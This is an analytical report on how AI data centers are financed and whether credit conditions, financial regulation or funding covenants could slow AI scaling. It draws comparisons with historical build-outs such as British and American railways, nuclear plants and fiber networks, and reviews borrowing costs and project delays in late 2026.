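# Credit conditions and financial regulation as ways of slowing AI scaling

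## How is AI infrastructure financed, and how could finance slow it?

AI infrastructure consists of the data centers, power connections and specialized chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. It has grown fast because much of the progress in AI has come from scaling, which means using more computing power, data and money to make AI systems more capable. Hyperscalers, the few very large companies that build and run data centers at global scale, do much of the building. They include Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (the parent of Google). Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the chips' computing power. Both supply computing power to frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, and Google is both a frontier developer and a hyperscaler.

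Much of the money for AI infrastructure comes from outside lenders and investors, so the pace of AI depends partly on what they will fund. A credit squeeze, meaning a period in which loans become more expensive, smaller or unavailable, might slow AI without anyone intending it. Governments, lenders or investors might also use finance deliberately to slow scaling that they consider dangerous. Some people who worry about those dangers want a pause, which is a deliberate halt to, or limit on, training more capable AI, usually tied to safety conditions. Whether finance could bring about a slowdown or a pause depends on how money turns into AI capability.

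### From money to capability

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, itemized the cost of a campus for AI training that would draw 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building would cost about $2.2 billion, and substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection would add roughly $0.4 billion. The chips, servers, networking and storage would cost another $5.6 billion, about two-thirds of the $8.2 billion total.

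Companies divide the resulting computing power among training, research and customers. Training fits a new model to data, and in research, engineers test ideas in smaller runs before they commit to a large one. Companies serve customers through inference, which means running finished models to answer requests, and the revenue helps pay for the next round of building. Training can take place far from any city, wherever power is plentiful, while inference often has to run near users so that answers arrive quickly.

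Funding can take years to produce AI capability, partly because grid connections and permits can take several years. Hyperion, a data center that Meta (the owner of Facebook) is building in Louisiana, raised its debt in October 2025 and should start operating in 2029. Chips can be added faster once a powered building exists. If a bank refuses a loan today, it therefore mostly prevents computing power from being added some years from now and doesn't affect chips already running. Data centers also need electricity, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes electricity infrastructure as the binding constraint in many locations. Where that is true, somewhat more expensive credit may change little.

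The usual measure of the buildout is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. In March 2026, *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) put the expected total for the year at about $700 billion for five hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the companies' own guidance at the end of October and got $720 billion to $740 billion for the four without Oracle, up from a little over $640 billion in January. Those four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

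That total includes some spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. The total also leaves out the neoclouds and much of the future rent that hyperscalers have promised to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets.

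### Where the money comes from

The first source is cash from a company's existing business. Search advertising and cloud services paid for most of the early buildout, and a company that spends its own cash doesn't need a lender's consent. This source is running short. According to figures from the bond manager PIMCO in International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026), capital expenditure at the five largest hyperscalers would absorb 94 percent of their operating cash flow in 2026, up from 40 percent in 2023. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell to about $62 billion at Fitzgerald's four companies over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year before.

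A company can also sell new shares. Shareholders get a part of future profits but no fixed repayment, which gives the company leeway if profits are low. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). But new shares dilute the existing owners. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, write in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that companies have turned to debt partly because AI share prices are volatile and the periods in which a company can sell new shares are short.

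Corporate bonds are the most direct form of that debt. Investors lend to the company as a whole, so it can draw on all of its earnings to repay them. The company pays the interest rate on safe government debt plus an extra amount called the spread. Large US technology companies had raised $223 billion through bonds in 2026 by early September, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*. The Bank of England notes that hyperscalers owed only 3 percent of outstanding high-quality US corporate bonds at the end of 2025, but issued more than 15 percent of the new ones in the first months of 2026. Weaker borrowers sell high-yield or "junk" bonds at larger spreads, and AI companies now also borrow heavily in that market.

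Banks lend under rules that don't apply to other lenders. Regulators set each bank a capital requirement, the minimum share of its assets that it must fund with shareholders' money, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. How much capital a loan requires depends on its risk weight, the percentage by which the bank multiplies the loan when calculating the capital it needs. If the requirement is 8 percent, a $1 billion loan requires $80 million of shareholders' money at a risk weight of 100 percent and $120 million at 150 percent. Banks do lend to data centers, but Aldasoro and colleagues explain that a half-built site with an uncertain power supply and a single tenant may fall outside what banks and bond buyers usually accept.

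Companies often finance such projects through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and carries its debt. In the best-known case, Hyperion, Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion toward a total of about $30 billion. Meta will rent the site under a series of four-year leases. It can leave when a lease ends, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. The arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's books, but Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the venture pays at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, or over $5 billion more during the life of the debt.

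Many of the lenders to these vehicles provide private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. Lender and borrower negotiate directly and can write covenants to suit the project. A covenant is a promise in a loan contract that gives the lender certain rights if the borrower breaks it, such as the right to demand early repayment. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of all private credit.

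Suppliers of chips and cloud services can benefit from helping their customers borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a vehicle that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company that gains from the sale, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt with this support pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 percent. Part of that gap exists because holders of the unsupported debt are repaid last. Other suppliers buy shares in their customers, who spend the money on the suppliers' products. Critics such as Ramzanali call this circular financing, since it can make demand look stronger than it is.

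Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers' computing needs to require roughly $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. The bank expects more than half of that to come from outside capital, including about $800 billion from private credit. Hyperscalers tend to buy the chips with their own money and let others borrow for the buildings and power equipment, where debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost.

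### How credit can bind

Credit can hold a project back by becoming more expensive or by becoming unavailable. More expensive credit raises the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require before they will fund a project. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and lenders supply 80 percent, or $8 billion. If the interest rate on that debt rises by two percentage points, the project pays $160 million more in interest each year.

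Whether an extra $160 million would stop a project depends on how much cash the project has to spare. Hyperion has little, with $1.12 of available cash for every $1 due on its debt (Schmedders 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*). With the same margin and a starting interest rate of 6.5 percent, the $10 billion project would owe $520 million a year in interest and have about $62 million to spare. The extra $160 million would exceed that, so the tenant would have to pay higher rent or the project would not go ahead. A rich tenant may well pay. Meta accepted an extra percentage point on $27 billion just to keep the debt off its balance sheet, which suggests that a modest rise in rates would not deter it from building.

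Refusal to lend is harsher. If lenders will cover only 60 percent of the same $10 billion project, its owners must put in $4 billion of their own money instead of $2 billion, and if lenders withdraw altogether, the owners must fund all of it. A hyperscaler might manage that for a few sites, but a young company that depends on borrowing could not. Refusal can also affect projects that already have loans. If a loan falls due before the project has earned enough to repay it, the borrower must refinance, replacing the old loan with a new one on the terms available at the time.

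Schmedders describes how lenders could begin refusing to lend. Many AI investments that look separate depend on the same few technology companies. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit to negative, it did the same for the financing vehicles behind two of Meta's data centers. If the largest customers cut their spending plans, investors might mark down several holdings at once and become less willing to fund new projects, even though nobody had missed a payment.

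Epoch AI was less concerned, concluding in August 2026 that finance is unlikely to be the near-term limit on computing power at the frontier. Its main evidence is that investors tied nearly $50 billion of debt to a building program that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. This is good evidence that lenders will back a young developer, but weaker evidence that they would do so in harder times, because Google and Broadcom supported the deals, which were made before credit for AI tightened in late 2026.

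### Brakes and levers

A credit squeeze of this sort would slow AI without anyone planning it. It would start when lenders feared losing their money and end when that fear passed. These lenders care about whether the rent will be paid, so they may prefer a careless developer with a strong guarantor to a careful one without. A rule or funding condition adopted deliberately to slow AI could, at least in principle, target the largest training runs or developers with poor safety practices.

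Finance could be used to slow AI scaling in four ways. Regulators could raise the capital that banks must hold against loans to AI projects, which would make those loans more expensive or scarcer. Lawmakers could require AI developers to hold capital against the harm their systems might cause, so that riskier work would tie up more money. Disclosure rules and limits on what pension funds and other investors may own could reduce the number of buyers for AI debt and shares. Lenders and investors could also attach safety conditions to their funding, such as a covenant that stops further payments if a developer skips an agreed test.

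Many of the people who want tighter rules on AI finance are trying to prevent a financial crisis, not to slow AI for the sake of safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reported that the central bank counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the technology companies' books. The bank worries that investors could lose a great deal of money at the same time. Such risks fall under macroprudential policy, the rules meant to protect the whole financial system and not only single firms. Regulators and central banks must also act within their mandates, the purposes and powers that the law gives them. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) defines the committee's main responsibility as finding and reducing risks to the resilience of the British financial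 system. Dangerous AI models would therefore concern the committee only so far as they threatened that system.

Protecting financial stability can conflict with slowing AI. The Bank of England regards share sales like Alphabet's as potentially good for stability, because shares absorb losses and leave a company more room to borrow later. But Alphabet's sale also gives a frontier AI company another $85 billion. Ramzanali wants Congress to restrict circular investment and opaque debt to limit the damage from a crash. Those restrictions might well slow construction, but if a crash left data centers stranded, Ramzanali would have the government keep them running as a public cloud.

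## Have credit crunches stalled earlier technologies?

Like AI, railways, nuclear plants, fiber-optic networks and offshore wind farms all depended on outside money, and in each case credit tightened while companies were still building them. New construction or new orders fell steeply each time, though the technologies stayed in use. Tight credit was never the only cause of the drop, and sometimes it wasn't the main one.

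### British railways after 1847

In the mid-1840s, British investors set out to expand a railway network of about 2,000 miles to several times its size. Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Almost all the money came from private individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Liberty Street Economics, a blog by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that investors paid 10 percent at the start, and the company called for the rest once it had permission and began to build. Much of the funding therefore depended on investors keeping promises they had made when conditions were better.

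Credit tightened in stages, beginning in October 1845, when the Bank of England raised its lending rate and railway shares began a long fall. After the harvest failed in 1846, Britain paid for imported food with gold, and an 1844 law required the Bank to back new notes with gold or government debt. The Bank raised rates again in April and August 1847. In one week that October, several banks failed or stopped paying depositors. The panic eased after the government let the Bank issue notes beyond the legal limit, and by December interest rates were well below their panic levels.

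The credit crunch of 1847 barely slowed railway construction. Investment reached £43.9 million that year, about 7 percent of British output, and was still £33.1 million in 1848. The network grew by 1,400 miles in 1848, more than in any other year of the boom. Odlyzko explains that companies had already spent so much that a small return on a finished line looked better than nothing from an abandoned one. Other borrowers suffered first, and more than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September 1847 while railways continued to absorb capital.

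The building boom ended because the new lines earned poor returns. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, found that promoters had promised construction costs of about £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile. Actual costs were 50 to 100 percent higher, and revenue on the new lines was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, hid some of this with false accounts, but profits also fell sharply at honest, well-run companies. They cut dividends in 1849, by which time an index of railway shares had lost 64 percent. Investment then dropped to about £10 million a year and stayed near that level through the 1850s. By 1852 the companies had opened a little more than half of the mileage that Parliament had approved between 1844 and 1848.

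The established companies ended up with much of the enlarged network. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) argues that these companies promoted new routes and bought other lines to defend their positions. They might all have done better if none had expanded, but a company that held back would have lost traffic to its rivals. Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses, while bondholders and the owners of lines that larger companies bought usually did well. Construction boomed again in the 1860s, and Odlyzko estimates that real investment was about as large then as in the 1840s.

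### American railroads after 1873

American railroads relied more on bonds, many of which Europeans bought. In December 1872, a banker named James Lees warned that a crash was coming because railroads had wasted so much of this money, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The collapse started at Jay Cooke & Co., a bank that was financing the Northern Pacific, a line meant to link Duluth on Lake Superior with Seattle. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016), investors lost confidence in 1872 after learning that another railroad, the Union Pacific, had used a shell company to inflate its costs and collect larger subsidies. A near panic in September 1872 then closed the bond market to the Northern Pacific. Cooke funded the railroad with depositors' money for another year, then stopped paying depositors on September 18, 1873. Runs on other banks followed.

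U.S. railroads added 7,379 miles in 1871 but only 1,711 in 1875, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*. Annual additions did not exceed the 1871 figure until 1881. The table compares this decline with the British one, starting each from its peak year.

| Years after peak | British investment, £ million (peak 1847) | Percent of peak | New American miles (peak 1871) | Percent of peak |
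|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 100 | 7,379 | 100 |
| 1 | 33.1 | 75 | 5,870 | 80 |
| 2 | 24.8 | 56 | 4,097 | 56 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 30 | 2,117 | 29 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 23 | 1,711 | 23 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 22 | 2,712 | 37 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 22 | 9,846 | 133 |

The match is partly luck, since one series measures money and the other miles. But the two declines were nearly the same for four years, even though the panic came in the peak year in Britain and two years after the peak in America. If panics had driven the declines, their timing should have made more difference. A second series, NBER's quarterly *Miles of Railroad Track Laid on Main Lines for United States*, shows that railroads laid 46 percent less track in the first half of 1873 than in the first half of 1872, months before Cooke failed. The panic can't have started that drop, although credit may have played some part in it because bond buyers were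 already nervous.

The panic probably made the slump longer. It set off a depression of more than five years, and the government kept money tight. President Grant vetoed a bill that would have put more currency into circulation, and an act of 1875 committed the country to returning to the gold standard. *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2012) found that more than half of all American corporate bonds had defaulted by the end of the decade. *Corporate bond default risk* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2011) put defaults in 1873–1875 alone at 36 percent of the market.

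Mass defaults of this kind do not always slow the wider economy. Giesecke and colleagues found that between 1866 and 2010, crises in the corporate bond market had no significant effect on output, whereas banking crises did lasting damage. Bank lending rose shortly after bond defaults, which suggests that large companies found other lenders. In 1873, both kinds of crisis happened at once. The health of the banks therefore matters for AI, because the largest borrowers could probably raise money elsewhere if only bond buyers stopped lending.

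Buyers with cash bought bankrupt railroads cheaply. James J. Hill, a Minnesota steamboat owner, and three partners bought the St. Paul and Pacific in 1878 for roughly $5 million, although Hill valued its assets at more than $19 million, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Hill, James J. (1838–1916)*. The sellers were Dutch investors who held the railroad's bonds. The new owners could then issue bonds worth up to $10,000 per mile of track they completed, according to the Society's *St. Paul and Pacific Railroad*. The Northern Pacific took longer. Its builders reached Bismarck in June 1873, stopped until 1879 and finished in 1883, according to *Section 4* of North Dakota Studies' history of the state.

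### Nuclear plants, fiber and offshore wind

American electric utilities financed nuclear plants largely with bonds and shares, which they expected to repay from state-regulated electricity prices. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978, then none for decades. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Most of this collapse came before the Federal Reserve pushed short-term interest rates above 19 percent in 1981. Credit played some part, because inflation and expensive oil had already weakened the utilities' finances in 1974. The larger reason was that growth in electricity demand had dropped from about 7 percent a year to less than 3, so utilities no longer needed the plants.

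High interest rates did more harm to reactors already under construction. A plant earns nothing until it opens, and interest accumulates in the meantime. New safety rules, many adopted after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, stretched construction to ten years or more. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, started five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it had abandoned. Yet the number of operating American reactors rose from about 70 in 1980 to more than 110 in 1990, because utilities were still completing older orders.

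In the late 1990s, telecom companies financed their fiber networks with junk bonds, new shares and loans from equipment makers. Odlyzko estimates that the American long-haul networks, which carry data between cities, cost around $100 billion. Share prices began falling in March 2000, and by October 2002 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had lost 80 percent of its value, according to Ramzanali. Junk-bond buyers stopped funding new carriers. American telecom companies roughly halved their capital expenditure between 2000 and 2003, and their spending was still below its peak two decades later.

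Easier credit would not have saved many of these carriers, because they had laid far more fiber than anyone could use. They had believed claims that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers had also learned to send many more signals through each strand, which added to the surplus. Fraud delayed some failures, most famously that of WorldCom, a large carrier that hid its weakness with about $11 billion of false accounting before it went bankrupt in 2002. New owners bought some of the networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build. An investor from Singapore paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing, which had spent billions on its cables.

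Offshore wind had a shorter crisis. Developers borrow much of the cost of a wind farm, often against an electricity price that a government auction has fixed years in advance. When inflation and interest rates rose in 2022, many of those prices no longer covered the cost of building. European developers committed almost no money to new offshore farms that year. In July 2023 the Swedish utility Vattenfall halted a large British project, citing cost increases of up to 40 percent. Britain's auction that September received no offshore wind bids, and in the autumn Denmark's Ørsted gave up two projects off New Jersey.

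Interest rates were only part of the problem, since turbines, steel and installation ships had all become more expensive. Britain raised the maximum price in its next auction by two-thirds, and developers bid again in 2024, although interest rates had barely come down. European developers had already committed a record €30 billion or so in 2023. Vattenfall sold its British project to RWE, a larger German utility. Lenders and developers were willing to go ahead at high interest rates as long as the electricity price covered the cost.

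### Why railways recovered and reactors did not

Tight credit slowed all five build-outs mainly by making existing trouble worse. Investors were already learning that revenue would be lower or costs higher than they had expected, and higher borrowing costs removed whatever margin was left. The slowdown also took time to appear, because builders tended to finish the projects they had started.

Users often benefited from infrastructure that lost investors money. Campbell and Turner calculated that passengers had no alternative route around 67 percent of the segments in the British rail network in 1843, compared with 29 percent in 1850. Internet companies later bought or leased unused fiber at low prices, which made services such as online video easier to start. If cheap leftover infrastructure always helped in this way, a credit crunch would delay a technology for a few years and then speed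 up the next wave.

Nuclear power did not follow that course. A railroad can open in stages and earn money from each finished stretch, but a reactor that is 60 percent complete produces no electricity. A buyer would have to raise billions more to finish it and obtain an operating license. Finished reactors did sometimes sell cheaply. In 1999 AmerGen bought the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for about $100 million, most of it for the fuel. The purchase kept an existing plant running but did not lower the cost of building new ones.

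Demand mattered even more. Settlers and wheat filled Hill's trains, so lenders had a reason to pay for the next mile of track. Bond buyers overlooked many problems when they saw such prospects. Giesecke and colleagues note that the Seaboard Air Line Railway defaulted or reorganized six times between 1905 and 1944 and kept finding new lenders. American utilities had little need for new power plants in the 1980s, and the cost of building reactors had risen with experience instead of falling, so cheaper credit in the 1990s did not bring orders back. Whether a technology recovered seems to have depended much more on what lenders expected the next unit to earn than on how severe the crunch had been.

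### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI investment is large enough to compare fairly with the railroads. Ramzanali notes that hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 is on course to be a larger share of American output than any earlier project was at its peak, except the Louisiana Purchase and perhaps the railroads.

Most spending on AI data centers goes into chips and other computing equipment, which age quickly. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. Construction of the Northern Pacific railroad stopped at Bismarck for almost as long, and the builders could resume where the track ended. Chips from a data center that stood idle for six years might still run, but newer ones would do far more work with the same electricity. The buildings and grid connections would keep their value better, and may prove more useful to later builders because new grid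 connections take so long.

Because chips age quickly, a long credit squeeze could also hurt AI more than it hurt railways. American railroads still added about 11,500 miles between 1874 and 1878, in the worst of the slump, and the old track stayed in service. AI companies must keep buying chips just to hold their position. However, trained models and research methods don't wear out and cost almost nothing to keep, so they would remain if their developer went bankrupt.

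AI technology is also harder to separate from its expansion than railway technology was. British trains did not slow down when companies spent less on new lines after 1847. Much of the progress in AI comes from scaling, so a halt in construction would hold back the technology itself to some degree. Better methods could make up part of the difference by getting more out of existing chips.

Most of the new fiber carriers also had no other business to support them, whereas several of the largest AI builders earn large profits elsewhere. Ramzanali expects a bust to put some neoclouds out of business and lead hyperscalers to halt projects, especially at sites they do not own. The nearest precedent may be the established British railways, which feared losing ground to rivals and so kept building while their shares fell. Even they cut back once it was clear that the new lines would not be profitable.

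Five well-known slumps are also a biased sample, since few people write histories of credit squeezes that had no effect. They are more useful as a guide to timing. British railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, but railway spending did not peak until 1847. AI builders also commit money years ahead, so high spending in the months after credit tightened in late 2026 would not show that the squeeze had failed. New leases, chip orders and loan agreements should fall first.

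## Did tighter credit slow AI construction in late 2026?

AI companies found it harder and more expensive to borrow between September and early December 2026. The weakest borrowers were affected most, while the largest companies kept raising tens of billions of dollars. Developers delayed or cancelled many data centers that year, but power shortages and local opposition explain more of those decisions than credit does.

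### From discounts to double-digit interest

The first signs of tighter credit came from junk bonds. When investors want a higher return than a bond's interest rate provides, the borrower has to sell the bond for less than it will repay. CleanSpark, a bitcoin mining company that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, so it received about $35 million less than it owes. It also pays 7.875 percent interest and must repay the debt in stages. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* summarized coverage of the sale from around the start of October by The Information, a technology news site. All four junk-bond sales for data centers since July had included a discount, compared with three of the ten before them.

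Meta's promise to rent a building had usually been enough to reassure investors, but now they also wanted compensation for the risk that the building would open late. In September, Oracle gave them a reason to worry about delays. The power supply for a data center it had agreed to rent in New Mexico was behind schedule, so Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, claiming that events beyond its control excused it from some of its obligations. People familiar with the project's $18 billion loan said Oracle would owe rent even if the power never arrived. Lenders nevertheless began reading their contracts more closely. Société Générale, SMBC and MUFG, three banks that had helped lead large loans for Oracle's data centers, became more selective, although no borrower had yet withdrawn a major deal.

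By the end of October, more than 30 bankers, fund managers and other financiers had told reporters that raising money was clearly harder than a few months earlier, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). At least 18 data-center financings in the junk-bond and risky-loan markets were yielding 10 percent or more. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer a larger discount and more interest to find buyers for a $5 billion loan to Volta, a neocloud, which pushed the yield above 11 percent. The investment firm Carlyle declined several deals. One hedge fund rejected a project because the contract let one party withdraw if construction ran more than three months late.

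Some lenders had no room for more technology loans. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was close to its limit for the sector, and that selling loans or passing on their risk could take five months. Insurers that share the risk of such loans had reported similar limits months earlier. Borrowers can't always get around these limits by offering a higher interest rate.

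Nebius, another neocloud, considered selling junk bonds in September and dropped the idea in October, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). But that same month it arranged a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup that it can spend on chips and data centers.

### The November selloff

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and many governorships. Two days later the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, fell 6.4 percent, erasing about $2.5 trillion in market value (Sunny K S, *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100*, 2026). The broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent and closed nearly 12 percent below its October 6 record (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). Among chipmakers, Nvidia lost 9 percent and AMD lost 17 percent.

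Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, attributed the Nasdaq Composite's fall to fear that the new governors would pause data-center construction. Higher interest rates made that fear worse because they had already limited how much smaller companies could raise, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). The Composite had also dropped by more than 500 points on four other days since mid-October, so investors were already nervous before the election.

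Lenders then pulled back further. On November 9, Reuters reported that some banks that had been eager to fund AI deals a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from leading technology companies. Two people, who did not name the lenders, said the change had come within days and extended to deals backed by Google or Anthropic. This caution followed a market fall and could pass quickly. But if it lasted, guarantees would be less effective at securing the very large loans they had made possible for young companies such as Anthropic.

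A guarantee from Google is less useful to a lender already holding a lot of debt that depends on Google. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, argued in October that AI projects might soon have more trouble finding investors willing to take on more risk tied to the same few guarantors than finding a strong guarantor. Citadel Securities was not predicting an imminent credit crunch.

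Share prices stayed volatile. In the week before the Bank of England published its stability report on November 26, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value, then regained part of it, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

### How much more expensive did borrowing become?

Between January and early November, the spread on 10-year hyperscaler debt widened by about 50 basis points (half a percentage point), according to a Bank of America analyst cited by Reuters. The spread for high-quality industrial companies with no ties to AI widened by about 20 basis points. Investors therefore came to see hyperscalers as riskier, both in absolute terms and relative to other strong companies.

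An extra 50 basis points on $50 billion of new bonds would cost a hyperscaler $250 million a year, a tiny fraction of hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Data-center owners faced a larger increase in borrowing costs. The yield on the highest-rated bonds backed by data centers rose from below 5 percent at the start of 2026 to nearly 7 percent in October. A project with thin margins could not cover that increase without charging higher rent.

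The table shows what some companies agreed to pay in the autumn.

| Borrower | Debt | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bonds | 6.15% |
| Meta | Bonds due in 2046 | 7.35% |
| Oracle | Bonds due in 2046 | 8.65% |
| CleanSpark | Junk bonds | 7.875%, plus a 1.5% discount |
| Volta | $5 billion loan | Yield above 11% |

The figures for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle come from company filings collected in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Investors usually want more interest for longer loans, so the table can't be used to rank all five companies by risk. But Meta and Oracle both borrowed for 20 years, and Oracle had to pay 1.3 percentage points more.

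Credit default swaps, which pay out if a company fails to repay its debt, give another measure of risk. On November 30, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about $2.3 million upfront and $500,000 a year, or $4.8 million in total. The same protection for Nvidia came to less than $700,000. These prices imply that traders saw a serious chance of CoreWeave defaulting.

Higher rates on safe government debt, rather than the riskiness of AI, appear to have caused more than half of the rise in technology companies' borrowing costs. Average yields on high-quality technology bonds were about 6 percent in late October, 1.4 percentage points higher than a year earlier. The spread on hyperscaler debt over government debt had widened by only half a point in 2026. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different bonds and periods.

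Central banks were raising interest rates. On September 16 the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase in three years, and officials projected no cuts through 2027 (Roytburg, 2026, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*). On October 28 it held the rate at 3.75 to 4 percent, though two of the twelve voters wanted another increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Inflation was 3.7 percent in September. Minutes of the October meeting showed that some officials had raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December (Central Banking, 2026, *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble*). At the start of December, that decision was still a week away.

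AI borrowing may have contributed to the rise. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in early autumn that large technology bond sales were crowding out other borrowers and helping to push up government bond yields. The Bank of England also thinks AI investment may be raising interest rates worldwide, although it puts more weight on energy prices after the conflict in the Middle East.

Most other companies did not face a credit squeeze. The Federal Reserve's November stability report found that corporate bond spreads were still below their long-run medians, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, reported that the average spread for high-quality borrowers was between 75 and 80 basis points at the end of the month. Brill manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco and so has an interest in the market, but the Federal Reserve's data also show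 low spreads.

### What the $4 trillion counts

The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from high-quality companies. By the Federal Reserve's count, debt sales related to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October and made up about 31 percent of high-quality bond sales by nonfinancial companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*). The Federal Reserve counts more kinds of borrowers and debt, so both totals could be right.

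The Bank also put hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This total includes their own debts, future rent on leases, commitments to buy computing power or equipment, and guarantees of other companies' debts. It is not a forecast of losses. If a hyperscaler guarantees a $1 billion loan to a neocloud, the full amount may count toward its exposure, but the hyperscaler pays nothing if the neocloud repays the loan. If the neocloud fails, selling its chips might cover part of the debt. With a lease, the hyperscaler pays over many years and gets the use of a building in return.

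The Federal Reserve made a similar count for seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom. It found more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and in contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the service. It warned that these sums are not directly comparable with debt, partly because they are not discounted for how far in the future the payments fall.

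Both central banks published these figures because they are concerned about losses spreading through the financial system, but the figures also matter for the pace of AI. A hyperscaler that has committed to renting a data center for years saves little by abandoning it, so existing commitments tend to keep construction going after credit tightens. But those commitments leave the company less able to guarantee its next project.

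### Did companies build less?

Local opposition stopped 16 American data centers in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Planned investment in these projects totaled about $64 billion. Local governments rejected seven projects and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew five. The quarter ended in September, before credit was at its tightest, so these cancellations provide little evidence about whether tighter credit slowed construction.

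*美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) summarized Financial Times reporting that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026 by mid-October. This broader count also doesn't separate funding from other causes, such as power and permits. Delays were common even before the autumn. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that half of the year's new capacity might arrive late.

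Power shortages, politics and credit are also hard to separate because a problem in one can cause problems in another. In New Mexico, a late power connection led Oracle to send its notice, which made lenders warier of other projects. In November, an election result led investors to sell shares, and the fall in share prices made banks more reluctant to lend. In both cases, tighter credit spread the problem to companies that had no part in it. A neocloud with local support and a working power connection might still pay more for its next loan because Oracle's site lacked electricity.

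Capital-expenditure plans show no slowdown. By the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had raised their combined plans for 2026, but that was before the November selloff, and the companies had already spent or committed most of the year's money. In a more informative forecast from December, the rating agency S&P estimates that the six largest hyperscalers could invest more than $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

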